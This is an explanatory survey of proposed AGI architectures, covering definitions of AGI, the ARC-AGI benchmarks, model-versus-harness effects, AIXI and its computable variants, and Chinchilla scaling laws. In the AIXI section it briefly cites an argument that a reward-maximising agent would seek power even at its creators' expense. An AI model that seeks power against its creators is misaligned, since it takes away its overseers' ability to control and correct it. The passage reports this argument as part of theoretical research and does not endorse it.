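# Proposed AGI architectures compared: claims and evidence on scaling, memory and reasoning

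## What an AGI architecture is and what kinds of claim are made for one

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that can learn or do roughly the full range of what humans can. An AGI architecture is a design for such a system that specifies its parts, how they connect and what form its knowledge takes. Companies, open-source projects and mathematicians have proposed such designs. Some have built and tested a system, others have a plan, and a few have proved theorems about an agent that no computer could run.

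Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, traces the term AGI to a small group of researchers who kept working on thinking machines through the 1990s, when most of the field had given up on the idea. These researchers cared about breadth of ability, but Musser reports that many people now use the term for superhuman ability, which is a separate matter. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were barely articulate but would attempt almost anything a user could put into words. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google concludes that AGI arrived with those models. Joscha Bach, one of the early AGI researchers, disagrees, saying that a truly intelligent system should not have to read the whole internet first.

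### Three definitions of AGI

OpenAI's Charter, which heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) dates to 2018, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Franzen's *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (2026) still gave this as the company's goal when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and said that the model likely marked the onset of AGI.

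ARC Prize, a nonprofit foundation that tests AI systems, defines AGI by learning rather than output. Under its definition, an AGI can learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human.

In 2007, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a mathematical measure of intelligence. It scores an agent by its expected reward across all environments that a computer program could generate, giving more weight to simpler ones. The measure doesn't set a score at which an agent counts as an AGI, and nobody can compute it exactly.

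The same machine can meet one of these definitions and fail another. If a company spent enormous sums training a system on each of a thousand occupations, the system might meet OpenAI's definition but fail ARC Prize's, because a person learns a new job from far less experience. A system that picked up unfamiliar games as fast as a person but could not do an office job would fail OpenAI's definition, even if it showed promise under ARC Prize's.

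### The ARC-AGI tests

ARC Prize has built a series of tests around its definition, and much of the evidence about architectures comes from them. Versions 1 and 2 consist of grid puzzles. The test-taker usually sees two to five pairs of coloured grids, works out the unstated rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, *ARC-AGI-2*, 2025). Version 2 keeps this format but combines several rules or steps in one puzzle. Version 3, released in 2026, consists of games, which *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes as a change from static to interactive reasoning. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells, has a handful of keys and a click, and receives no instructions, so it must act to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning. The foundation admits a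 game only if at least two of ten members of the public can finish it without having seen it before. It scores each level by dividing a mid-ranking human finisher's number of actions by the system's and squaring the result, so a system that takes 100 actions where the person took 10 earns 1%. Developers can train on the public tasks, so the foundation also keeps hidden sets. Version 3 has 25 public games, 55 semi-private ones for testing commercial models over the internet, and 55 fully private ones for a competition. The official leaderboard excludes public scores. Comparing public and hidden scores requires care because *ARC-AGI-3* describes the public games as easier, while ARC Prize's current testing policy describes them as harder than the semi-private set.

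### Networks, weights and training

A neural network is a program that turns numbers into other numbers through layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed function. In training, a procedure compares the network's output with the desired output and shifts every weight slightly to reduce the error. After training, the weights normally stay fixed during use.

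The transformer, introduced in 2017, is the kind of neural network behind most current language models. It works on a sequence of tokens, which are words, pieces of words or fragments of other data. Its central operation is attention. For each token, the network computes how relevant other tokens in the sequence are and mixes in information from them in proportion. In "Anna lent Ben her keys", attention lets the network draw on "Anna" when it processes "her". The context window is the stretch of tokens the network can take into account at once. Text outside it can affect the next output only if training has left a trace of it in the weights or another program puts it back into the window.

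Pretraining comes first and uses the most varied data. The network learns to predict each next token in a very large body of text. Nobody has to label the answers, since the text itself contains them. Agüera y Arcas argues that this narrow task has broad effects, because predicting well requires a good deal of knowledge about the world as well as grammar. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, the dominant approach in AGI research from 2019 to 2024 was to increase pretraining data and computation without further changing the architecture.

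In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions, receives numerical rewards and changes to earn more of them. *Thinking Beyond Tokens* (Qureshi, Sapkota et al., 2025) cites the Go program AlphaGo as a landmark of the method. With a language model, the action may be writing code to solve a problem, and the reward may come from a program that checks whether the code runs correctly.

### Architecture, model and harness

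A product name such as "GPT-6 Astra" refers to an architecture, a trained model and a harness all at once. The architecture is the layout, for instance a transformer of a certain kind. The trained model is that layout with one particular set of weights, so two companies can train the same architecture on different data and get models with very different abilities. The harness is the software around the model that feeds it observations, gives it tools and selects which parts of the past remain in its context window.

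The distinction matters when someone credits or blames the architecture for what a model can do. Qureshi and colleagues correctly argued in 2025 that reinforcement learning from human feedback refines a language model's behaviour without changing its architecture. They also argued that the models' lack of abstraction, memory and goal-directed behaviour was architectural, so further scaling could not fix it. That prediction now looks partly wrong, because language models have since learned to work out the goals of unfamiliar games and pursue them. The 2025 argument does not settle whether this improvement came from better weights or better harnesses.

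A harness can greatly change a model's score without any change to the model's weights. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that the foundation hired researchers to build harnesses around a few public games and then tried them on the full public set. In a variant of one game, Anthropic's model Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% with no harness and 97.1% with one from Duke University. In another game it scored 0.0% both ways. The foundation concluded that the model could perceive the games well enough, and that scores from a harness people had tailored to known games were a poor measure of general ability.

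The boundary between model and harness also changes over time. According to the foundation, step-by-step written reasoning began as a harness that outside researchers built around GPT-3. OpenAI then developed it internally and released it as part of the model o1. Outsiders who pay for access to a commercial model cannot see what software or tools run behind it, so a score reported for the model may be partly due to software that only the developer knows about.

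### A framework for comparing architectures

*Towards a Category-theoretic Comparative Framework for Artificial General Intelligence* (de los Riscos, Corbacho and Arbib, 2026) gives the most explicit definition of "architecture". It treats an architecture as a blueprint and leaves the choice of algorithms to the builder. Formally, an architecture is a triple, *A* = (*G*, *Know*, *T*). *G* is the set of modules and their permitted connections. *Know* covers the kinds of knowledge the agent may hold and what it may do with them, such as update, combine or discard them. *T* contains the constraints that any working version must satisfy and the links between modules and knowledge.

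In one of their everyday examples, two doctors follow the same routine of observing, deciding, treating and evaluating. When patients don't fit the existing categories, one doctor can split a disease into two. The other can only revise figures, such as lowering a treatment's estimated success from 80% to 60%, and so has to force a new disease into an old category. The doctors have the same *G* but differ in *Know*. In another example, two robots that travel to a café every day have the same *Know* but differ in *G*. Both use the same rule to correct their time estimates, but one treats traffic, weather and time of day as a single block and updates everything at once, while the other makes separate predictions and corrects only the part that went wrong.

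Designs with similar parts can differ in the constraints they must satisfy. A reinforcement learning agent must satisfy the Bellman equation, which sets the value of a situation equal to the immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows. A Bayesian agent with similar parts must instead revise its beliefs by the rules of probability.

The working paper describes architectures using category theory, the mathematics of objects and the structure-preserving maps between them. Here the objects are architectures and the maps are translations from one to another. Many agents can realise the same architecture. For example, a reinforcement learner may store its value estimates in a table or in a neural network without changing its architecture. The paper covers four cases.

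| Architecture | How the modules connect | Form of knowledge | Main constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | One loop: choose an action, interact, update | A single set of parameters | Parameters encode expected reward and obey the Bellman equation; the next step depends only on the present state and action |
| Causal reinforcement learning | Two coupled loops | Parameters for acting, plus a separate causal model | Part of the knowledge must be causal |
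| Schema-based learning | Several loops through perception, memory and decision modules | A changing collection of schemas, which are reusable units of knowledge | Left to a later paper |
| AIXI | One loop over the whole history of interaction | A weighted set of computable environments | Simpler environments start with more weight; beliefs follow Bayes' rule; actions aim at the highest expected reward |

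De los Riscos and colleagues do not rank these systems by performance, and they leave testing to future work. Some of the theory is also unfinished. Their appendix states theorems, for example that AIXI cannot be divided into independent modules, but they list developing and proving these results among their next tasks, so the statements are conjectures for now. A more serious gap for present-day AI is that the framework requires an update inside a module to match the corresponding update of knowledge exactly. A table of values meets this condition, but a neural network generally does not, because adjusting its weights to correct one estimate tends to disturb others. De los Riscos and colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet worked out a looser condition.

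None of the four cases is a language model, but the same questions apply to one reasonably well. Its modules are a transformer and whatever the harness connects to it. Its knowledge is in the fixed weights and the changing text of the context window. Training pushes the weights toward accurate prediction and high reward, but no constraint guarantees that the resulting model follows the rules of probability or any other law. The framework is already helpful as a list of questions to ask about a design, but it does not yet provide a way to judge which design is better.

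### Measurements, designs and theorems

Claims about AGI architectures rest on three different kinds of support, and each is open to a different kind of attack.

A measured result concerns a finished system. For example, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% on the semi-private games with one harness and 99.9% with another. A clearly different result on a repeat test would count against such a figure, and this could well happen because ARC Prize's policy is to use a single run rather than an average. Signs that the test had leaked into the training data would also count against it. ARC Prize found such a sign with Google's Gemini 3 on the older grid puzzles, where the model's written reasoning used the puzzles' number code for colours even though the prompt had never mentioned it. Even a sound measurement applies to the whole system, weights and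 harness together, so crediting one component requires an ablation, an experiment that removes or replaces that component and measures again.

Schema-based learning is one design that nobody has yet built at scale. De los Riscos and colleagues expect it to offer some protection against catastrophic forgetting, the loss of old skills when a network learns new ones, because each update changes only the schemas in use. The reasoning is plausible, but they describe the benefit as potential and report no experiment. The claim would be weaker if a large version forgot as much as rival systems, or if an ablation showed that a system did just as well without the schemas. The lack of a working version is much weaker evidence against a design, since good ideas also go without funding. A design can also fail because it is so loosely specified that its designers could explain away any outcome.

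Some claims about AGI architectures are theorems about an ideal agent, which experiments cannot refute. AIXI, Hutter's mathematical definition of such an agent, considers every computable hypothesis about its environment and chooses the action with the highest expected reward. No agent can score higher on Legg and Hutter's measure, provided that AIXI and the measure weight environments in the same way. However, AIXI needs unlimited computation and assumes that its reward signal correctly represents what the agent should pursue. A critic can therefore accept the proof and still deny that it has any bearing on a machine with limited computation. Anyone who uses the theorem to support a real system also has to argue that the system is close enough to the ideal for the conclusion to apply.

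## AIXI: an ideal agent with unlimited computation

Marcus Hutter proposed AIXI, his definition of an ideal agent, in 2000. He combined two older theories, using Ray Solomonoff's theory of induction from the 1960s for learning and, for planning, sequential decision theory, the mathematics of choosing a series of actions under uncertainty. *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2009) treats AIXI as a definition of optimal behaviour with unlimited computation and uses it as a guide for designing practical algorithms.

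### How AIXI learns and chooses

In each cycle, the agent performs an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward. In a maze, the action might be "left", the observation might be the walls around the agent, and the reward might be 10 for reaching a piece of cheese. The agent knows nothing about the environment except the record of these exchanges, called the history.

AIXI assumes that some computer program produces the observations and rewards from the agent's actions, and it treats every possible program as a hypothesis. Hutter represents these programs as strings of bits run on a fixed universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. A program of ℓ bits starts with weight 2^(−ℓ), the chance of producing it by tossing a coin for each bit. These starting weights, called the Solomonoff prior, favour simpler explanations, which have shorter programs,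 but give every computable explanation some weight.

AIXI learns by discarding, after each cycle, every program that would have produced a different history given the actions so far. The remaining programs keep their weights, and dividing each weight by the total turns them into probabilities. This scheme also covers environments that involve chance. Veness and colleagues note that the sum over programs is equivalent to a sum over probabilistic environments ρ, each with weight 2^(−K(ρ)), where K(ρ), the Kolmogorov complexity of ρ, is the length of the shortest program that computes ρ.

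To choose an action, AIXI considers every observation and reward that could follow it, the best action after each of those, and so on up to a fixed horizon. In full, the action at cycle t is

aₜ = arg max{aₜ} Σ{oₜrₜ} … max{aₜ₊ₘ} Σ{oₜ₊ₘrₜ₊ₘ} (rₜ + … + rₜ₊ₘ) Σ{q} 2^(−ℓ(q))

where the last sum covers every program q for which U(q, a₁…aₜ₊ₘ) = o₁r₁…oₜ₊ₘrₜ₊ₘ.

The letters a, o and r stand for actions, observations and rewards, and the braces show what each maximum or sum ranges over. U is the universal Turing machine, ℓ(q) is the length of program q in bits, and m is the number of cycles AIXI looks ahead beyond the present one. The formula is easiest to read from the right. The last sum is the total weight of the programs that reproduce the whole history so far and would then produce one particular future. The round brackets hold the total reward in that future. Each remaining Σ sums over the possible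 observations and rewards, each "max" picks the best action at that point, and "arg max" returns the best first action rather than its value. The weights do not add up to 1, but dividing them all by the same total would not change which action is best.

Suppose, for example, that only two programs fit the history, one of 3 bits and one of 5 bits. Their weights are 1/8 and 1/32, which normalize to probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. The agent can choose action a or action b and considers only the next reward.

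| Action | Reward under the short program | Reward under the long program | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 0 | 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8 |
| b | 0 | 10 | 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 10 = 2 |

AIXI chooses b, although the long program, which predicts a reward of 10 for b, has a probability of only 0.2. If the reward turns out to be 0, AIXI discards the long program, and the short program's probability rises from 0.8 to 1. The expected reward is then 1 for a and 0 for b, so AIXI switches to a in the next cycle. If the reward had been 10, AIXI would have discarded the short program instead and stayed with b.

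AIXI needs no separate rule for when to explore. Suppose it assigns probability 0.8 to a short program describing its environment and 0.2 to a long one. Action *a* gives a reward of 1 under both programs, while *b* gives 0 under the short one and 4 under the long one. With one cycle left, *a* is worth 1 and *b* only 0.8, so AIXI chooses *a*. With two cycles left, choosing *a* twice earns 2, but trying *b* first reveals which program is correct. With probability 0.2 the agent earns 4 twice, and with probability 0.8 it earns 0 and then returns to *a* for 1. The average is 0.2 × 8 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.4, so AIXI tries *b*. As Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) point out in *From AGI to ASI*, this differs from a novelty bonus because AIXI explores only where it expects the information to increase its total reward.

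### What the theorems establish

The strongest result is a limit on the Solomonoff mixture's prediction error. In each cycle, the error is the squared difference between the true probability of each possible observation and reward and the probability the mixture gives it, summed over the possibilities and averaged over the histories that the true environment μ can produce. If μ is computable, the total error never exceeds K(μ) ln 2, however long the interaction lasts, where K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program for μ. For a 1,000-bit program, the limit is about 693. Because the limit is finite, the error per cycle must shrink towards zero.

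AIXI's total prediction error is limited because the true environment, μ, starts with a probability of at least 2^(−K(μ)) in the mixture. Whenever the mixture predicts worse than the true environment does, the true environment's share tends to grow, and it cannot grow beyond 1. A simple environment starts with a larger share, so the limit on error is lower. This limit applies only to what the agent experiences. According to *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015), AIXI learns to predict the value of the actions it takes, but generally not of those it never tries.

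AIXI is optimal in the sense that it earns the highest expected reward averaged over all computable environments with the Solomonoff weights. In the first example above, an agent that always chose *a* would have beaten AIXI if the short program had been true, and AIXI has the advantage only when averaging over both programs.

Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence turns this average into a score:

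Υ(π) = Σ{ν} 2^(−K(ν)) V(π, ν)

Here π is a policy, a rule that gives an action for every history. The sum covers every environment ν in the class, and V(π, ν) is the expected total reward that π earns in ν, with later rewards discounted and the total scaled to lie between 0 and 1. AIXI gets the top score almost by definition, because it chooses its actions to maximise the same weighted sum. The theorem is informative only if one accepts that the weighted sum is the right measure of intelligence. Genewein and colleagues mention the objection that performance averaged over all computable worlds may be irrelevant to usefulness in this one. They reply that restricting the set of worlds would also introduce strong assumptions.

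Hutter also proved that if some policy approaches the best possible performance over time in every environment in a class, an AIXI-style agent with a prior over that class will do so too. The class of all computable environments does not meet this condition, because it includes worlds where one wrong first action leads to zero reward forever and worlds where that same action is the only right one. No agent can know in advance which kind of world it is in. Laurent Orseau later showed that AIXI does not become optimal in all computable environments, even in the limit.

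### Incomputability

No computer can calculate AIXI's choices exactly. The agent would have to run infinitely many programs, some of which never finish, and no general procedure can determine whether a given program will finish (the halting problem).

AIXI is hard even to approximate. A quantity is limit computable if some program can produce a series of guesses that eventually settles on the right answer, even if the program cannot signal when it has settled. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) reports that AIXI is not limit computable, though a version that accepts a small loss of reward is. Genewein and colleagues report that some algorithms approach AIXI from below and improve with more computation. The brute-force versions, however, need very rapidly growing resources for steady gains in intelligence.

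Planning would take too much computation even if AIXI were given the correct predictions. With 4 actions and 16 possible combinations of observation and reward, each cycle multiplies the number of possible futures by 64, so there are more than a billion billion after ten cycles.

### Dependence on the reference machine

The length of a program depends on the machine that runs it. A task that takes a 20-bit program on one universal machine may take a 200-bit program on another, which changes the Solomonoff weights. This matters little for prediction in the long run. Any universal machine can simulate any other using a fixed translation program, so changing the machine changes the limit on total errors only by a constant. Leike and Hutter proved that no such result is possible for AIXI.

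One of Leike and Hutter's constructions starts with any computable policy, however poor, which they call the dogma. They then choose a universal machine that gives most of the initial weight to an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the dogma but gives zero reward forever once it deviates. If this environment has about 99% of the weight, deviating has an expected value below 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. AIXI therefore follows the dogma as long as the expected value of doing so is above 0.01. It never learns that deviating would not actually be punished, because the punishing environment and the normal one produce identical histories for an agent that follows the dogma. Leike and Hutter give the example of an agent that receives a reward of 1 for each bit it predicts correctly. If the dogma gets only every third bit right, so does AIXI, which is worse than guessing at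 random.

They also built a machine that makes AIXI indifferent between all actions when its lifetime is fixed at m cycles. Every program on this machine begins with m extra bits that scramble the agent's actions, and all scramblings have equal weight. Every action then leads to the same mixture of futures, so every policy counts as optimal.

These results undermine the optimality theorems. If AIXI uses a machine with a dogma built in, it can score arbitrarily close to the minimum on a Legg-Hutter test based on an ordinary machine. If the test is instead based on a suitably chosen machine, a policy of doing nothing scores almost as high as any policy can. Hutter had also proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter showed that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable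 environments, because for any policy one can construct an environment that rewards it and punishes a rival. They concluded that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence, though it may still serve as a gold standard.

Nobody has found a satisfactory rule for excluding strange machines. Markus Müller tried to derive a natural machine from how easily universal machines simulate one another, but the probability distribution he sought does not exist. Requiring short translation programs does not solve the problem either. In the example with a threshold of 0.01, the dogmatic machine needs only 7 extra bits to run programs written for the ordinary machine, and the translation in the other direction can also be short if the dogma is simple. Moreover, "short" has to be defined relative to some reference machine, so this rule still requires choosing one.

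A different repair adds exploration, as in Tor Lattimore's agent BayesExp, whose average performance converges to the optimum whatever the reference machine. Leike and Hutter doubt that such convergence is a good standard. To meet it, BayesExp has to take exploratory actions that it estimates are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. An agent can also meet the standard by walking into a trap, because no agent could do better once inside. The problem is milder in environments where every mistake is recoverable. For one class of these, Hutter had proved that a Bayesian agent converges to optimal behaviour, provided that it becomes ever more far-sighted.

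Genewein and colleagues suggest that the practical remedy may be to train an approximate predictor on as much data as possible from interesting sources. This could work where people supply the data, because the agent then doesn't have to discover everything through its own cautious choices. But the agent would then be optimal, at best, relative to the data its builders collected, and no longer relative to a neutral notion of simplicity.

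### The agent's absence from its own hypotheses

AIXI considers only computable environments but is not itself computable, so none of its hypotheses can contain a working copy of AIXI. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) compares the agent to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but doesn't imagine that the game is simulating them. A physical machine, by contrast, runs inside the world it is trying to predict, and events in that world can damage it, change it or switch it off.

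Wyeth and Hutter show that learning can fail under an obvious repair to AIXI, even in a very easy world where the reward equals the agent's last action, 0 or 1. The repaired agent, which they call joint AIXI, uses one Solomonoff mixture to predict its own actions along with its observations and rewards. For some sequences of actions, the probability that this mixture gives to the correct rewards falls towards zero. Ordinary AIXI's mixture keeps that probability above a fixed positive number, because one of its hypotheses is that the reward equals the action.

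This failure is a worst case, caused by actions that follow no computable pattern. Wyeth and Hutter do not know whether joint AIXI would ever choose those actions. They also found a change that partly fixes the problem. The Solomonoff mixture leaves some probability unassigned because some programs stop producing output. Rescaling the predictions to add up to 1 lets joint AIXI learn every deterministic environment. It is an open question whether a similar result holds for environments that involve chance.

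Another reply is to enlarge the set of hypotheses to meet a condition called a grain of truth, which requires the agent to give some probability to the correct hypothesis. Two AIXI agents in the same world violate this condition because each one's environment contains the other, which is incomputable. Adding each agent's policy to the other's set of hypotheses doesn't help, because the larger set changes how each agent acts and so makes the other's set incomplete again.

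Reflective oracles, which Fallenstein and colleagues introduced in 2015, avoid this circularity. A reflective oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions about the likely output of programs, including programs that consult the same oracle. An AIXI agent with access to one can represent worlds that contain agents like itself. Wyeth and Hutter consider this an excellent approach. One attraction is that some reflective oracles are limit computable, a better result than anyone has obtained for AIXI itself. Their main reservation is that the agent still has unlimited computation, so it is unclear what the theory implies for a machine that can improve itself.

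Meulemans and colleagues drop AIXI's boundary between agent and environment. Their "embedded" agents hold beliefs about whole universes, each of which produces both the agent's actions and its observations. An agent's own choice then becomes evidence about how similar agents will choose. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Classical game theory recommends defection even if the players are identical copies. An embedded agent expects its copy to make the same choice, so it can cooperate. The theory needs a predictor that can reason about universes containing agents that use the same predictor. Meulemans and colleagues prove that one exists and call it the Reflective Universal Inductor.

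This answers the objection that a universal agent cannot coherently include itself among its hypotheses. It also requires an agent to treat its choice as evidence about others, not only as a cause of what follows, which many decision theorists reject. The guarantee about behaviour is only that, when these agents play against one another, each ends up with a policy that is nearly the best by its own beliefs. Those beliefs can still be wrong about situations that never arose. Like AIXI, the agents are idealised, and a proof that a predictor exists does not provide a program that computes it efficiently.

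### Computable versions: AIXItl and MC-AIXI-CTW

Hutter defined a computable variant, AIXItl, which considers only programs of at most *l* bits and runs each for at most *t* steps per cycle. He proved that it does at least as well as any agent within those limits whose quality can be formally proved. AIXItl needs roughly *t* × 2^*l* steps per cycle. Even with *l* = 100, which is far too few bits for most useful software, that is about 10^30 × *t* steps.

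Veness and colleagues built MC-AIXI-CTW, the first version of AIXI that ran on an ordinary workstation, by replacing the two parts of AIXI that no computer could run. For learning, they replaced the set of all programs with a much smaller family of models that predict the next bit of experience from the most recent bits. The context tree weighting (CTW) algorithm efficiently averages their predictions, giving simpler models more initial weight. For planning, they used Monte Carlo tree search, which samples possible futures and concentrates on the promising ones instead of examining them all.

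"A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation" reports tests of its agent on nine small problems. The agent was not told the rules, but on eight of the problems it came close to the best possible performance with the resources shown below.

| Problem | What the agent has to do | Cycles of experience | Simulated futures per choice | Seconds per choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1D maze | Find the goal among four cells, with no useful observations | 5,000 | 250 | 0.1 |
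| Cheese maze | Find the cheese while sensing only adjacent walls | 2,500 | 500 | 0.5 |
| Tiger | Listen, then open the door that hides gold rather than a tiger; hearing is 85% reliable | 25,000 | 25,000 | 10.6 |
| Extended Tiger | The same, but listen while seated and stand up before opening a door | 50,000 | 25,000 | 12.6 |
| 4 × 4 grid | Reach one corner, with no useful observations | 25,000 | 500 | 0.3 |
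| Tic-tac-toe | Beat an opponent who moves at random | 500,000 | 2,500 | 4.1 |
| Biased rock-paper-scissors | Exploit an opponent who repeats rock after winning with it | 10,000 | 5,000 | 2.5 |
| Kuhn poker | Play a three-card poker game against an expert strategy | 5,000,000 | 250 | 0.1 |

The ninth problem was a version of Pac-Man in a 17 × 17 maze with four ghosts. The agent could sense only nearby walls, the smell of food, and whatever was in its line of sight. Nobody knows the best strategy for this game, so the agent's score can't be compared with an optimum. In the main comparison, MC-AIXI-CTW matched or beat two earlier general learning programs, U-Tree and Active-LZ, on every test problem.

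The experiments show that AIXI's two-part design can lead to a working general learner. They are weaker evidence for the theorems' practical value, because the working agent gave up much of what the theorems rely on. Its models were a tiny fraction of all programs, and it planned only 2 to 12 cycles ahead. Exploring often had no apparent benefit within so short a horizon, so Veness and colleagues made the agent act randomly during learning, at first in at least 90% of cycles. The agent also used a lot of experience for such small games. Half a million cycles of tic-tac-toe is at least tens of thousands of games, against an opponent with no strategy.

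### AIQI: acting well without a model of the environment

AIXI predicts what the environment will do and then searches through the possibilities. Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, asked whether an agent could match AIXI's guarantees without doing either. For each available action, their agent, AIQI (Universal AI with Q-Induction), predicts only the total reward it will collect over the next H cycles if it takes that action now. It then takes the action with the highest expected total, except that with a small probability τ it acts at random.

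AIXI can check its prediction of the next observation immediately, but AIQI has to wait H cycles to check a predicted total. Kim and Lee solve this problem with several predictors that take turns. Each predicts only once every N cycles, with N at least as large as H, so the outcome of its last prediction is always known before it makes the next.

For any margin ε, AIQI can provably be configured so that, with probability 1, its expected future reward eventually stays within ε of the best achievable in every environment of a given class. No deterministic agent, AIXI included, can meet this standard for margins below 1/4. AIQI can meet it because it sometimes acts at random, which keeps it from holding on to an untested belief forever. The proof requires strict settings. For a margin of 0.1 and a discount factor of 0.9, which makes each reward count for 90% as much as the one before it, at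 most one action in a thousand can be random, and AIQI must distinguish at least a thousand levels of total reward.

The central assumption, called a grain of truth, is that the hypotheses of AIQI's predictors include the correct distribution of the rewards AIQI will earn. Those rewards depend on its future behaviour, which depends on its predictors, so the assumption is circular in the same way as the problem of two AIXI agents. Reflective oracles satisfy it, but then the agent is no longer computable. The theorem also compares AIQI with the best achievable from its current situation. An agent that explored its way into a trap would still meet this standard, so Leike and Hutter's objection to BayesExp applies here too.

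AIQI also lacks AIXI's ability to learn from another agent's experience. If AIQI watches a player who starts with a move that would win with correct follow-up, but who usually makes a mistake later, it learns that the opening usually leads to a poor result and avoids it. AIXI learns how the game works, so it can work out that the opening wins with better play afterwards. Kim and Lee use an example of this kind to prove that AIQI can stay well below the optimum in this setting even when AIXI would reach it.

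Kim and Lee also built a computable version, AIQI-CTW, and compared it with MC-AIXI-CTW on biased rock-paper-scissors, Kuhn poker and the 4 × 4 grid, running each experiment eight times. AIQI-CTW earned more reward in the same running time on all three, mainly because it doesn't search through futures before acting. The comparison concerns speed rather than the best result each agent can reach. To keep running times manageable, Kim and Lee had MC-AIXI-CTW simulate only 40 futures per choice on the grid, where Veness and colleagues had used 500. They note that MC-AIXI-CTW can play optimally with far more computation.

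### What AIXI specifies about memory and reasoning

AIXI's memory is its entire history of actions, observations and rewards, and its formula has no operation for summarising, retrieving or forgetting any of it. An early observation that seemed meaningless can eliminate a hypothesis millions of cycles later. A working agent has to limit how much of its history it uses. In tic-tac-toe, one cycle takes 25 bits and MC-AIXI-CTW bases each prediction on at most the last 64, so it looks back less than three moves. That is enough only because every observation shows the whole board. The theory also leaves out the problem of catastrophic forgetting by assuming a perfect Bayesian learner, as Kim and Lee explain.

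AIXI reasons by exhaustive planning. It examines every future up to its horizon under every program consistent with its observations so far, and this is assumed to take no time. It therefore never has to decide which line of thought deserves more effort, when to stop thinking, or whether a rough answer would do. These are central design questions for a real machine, and AIXI's formula does not address them.

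The definition leaves almost everything else to the builder, including how to encode a camera image as an observation, which hypotheses to try first and where the agent's early experience should come from. The builder must also choose the horizon, how to discount later rewards, and the reward itself. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) extends AIXI from rewards to any continuous measure of how good a history is. It also cites an argument that maximizing reward would lead AIXI to seek power even at its creators' expense, whatever rewards they chose to give.

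According to *From AGI to ASI*, by Genewein and colleagues including Hutter and Legg, AIXI gives some theoretical support for training very large predictive models, but the theory has not been the main driver of modern AI. The paper compares it to thermodynamics, which does not directly provide a recipe for building a combustion engine.

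## Scaling: what more computation and data are claimed to buy

The companies behind today's leading models relied mainly on scaling, which means training larger networks on more data with more computation. In February 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told students at Stanford how the company had approached its early work: "Scaling deep learning seems to matter." According to The Stanford Daily's *Sam Altman projects AGI development, AI integration at TreeHacks* (2026), he recalled that this approach was very unpopular at first and that GPT-2, an early language model, showed it was right.

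It is well established that making a language model larger and training it on more data lowers its prediction error. Even the people who run AI laboratories disagree about whether that is enough to produce AGI.

### The Chinchilla scaling law

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that relates a model's prediction error to its size, data and computation. The best known comes from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), for which Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 transformers with between 70 million and about 16 billion weights. They fitted this formula to the results:

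L(N, D) = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

N is the number of weights, also called parameters, and D is the number of training tokens. L is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text. It is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 1/7 would have a loss of ln 7, or about 1.95.

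E is the loss of an ideal predictor. It is above zero because nobody can fully predict text. For example, after "she ordered a cup of", both "tea" and "coffee" are reasonable. The second term is the extra loss from a limited number of weights, and the third is the extra loss from limited training data. The constants A, B, a and b determine how quickly these two terms shrink.

Hoffmann and colleagues tested their findings by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, on 1.4 trillion tokens. With their published constants, the size term is 406.4/4,868, or 0.083, where 4,868 is about 70 billion to the power 0.34. The data term is 410.7/2,517, or 0.163. Adding both terms to the floor of 1.69 gives a predicted loss of 1.937. The table shows the same calculation for a model ten times as large trained on ten times the data, and for a corrected set of constants.

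| | Published constants (2022) | Corrected constants (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Floor, E | 1.69 | 1.8172 |
| A and a | 406.4 and 0.34 | 482.01 and 0.3478 |
| B and b | 410.7 and 0.28 | 2,085.43 and 0.3658 |
| Size and data terms, 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion tokens | 0.0835 + 0.1632 | 0.0815 + 0.0752 |
| **Predicted loss** | **1.937** | **1.974** |
| Size and data terms, ten times both | 0.0382 + 0.0856 | 0.0366 + 0.0324 |
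| **Predicted loss** | **1.814** | **1.886** |

Training takes roughly 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, so increasing both tenfold requires a hundred times the computation. With the published constants, this lowers the loss by about 6% and halves the avoidable part of it, which is the part above the floor. The geometric mean of the probabilities the model gives to the correct next token rises from 14.4% to 16.3%.

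*Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) corrected the constants by recovering 240 data points from a published chart and refitting the formula. One of the original authors confirmed that the original fitting program had stopped too early because it averaged the errors over the training runs instead of adding them up. Rounding b from 0.2849 to 0.28 caused a further error.

The correction changes the advice on how to divide training computation between model size and data. Under the published constants, giving Chinchilla 1% more data would lower its loss by 0.00046, while 1% more weights would lower it by 0.00028. By those constants, a developer should have trained a smaller model on much more data, about 70 tokens per weight. Under the corrected constants, both gains are about 0.00028, so Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per weight was already close to the best. This agrees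 with the results of two other methods that Hoffmann and colleagues used.

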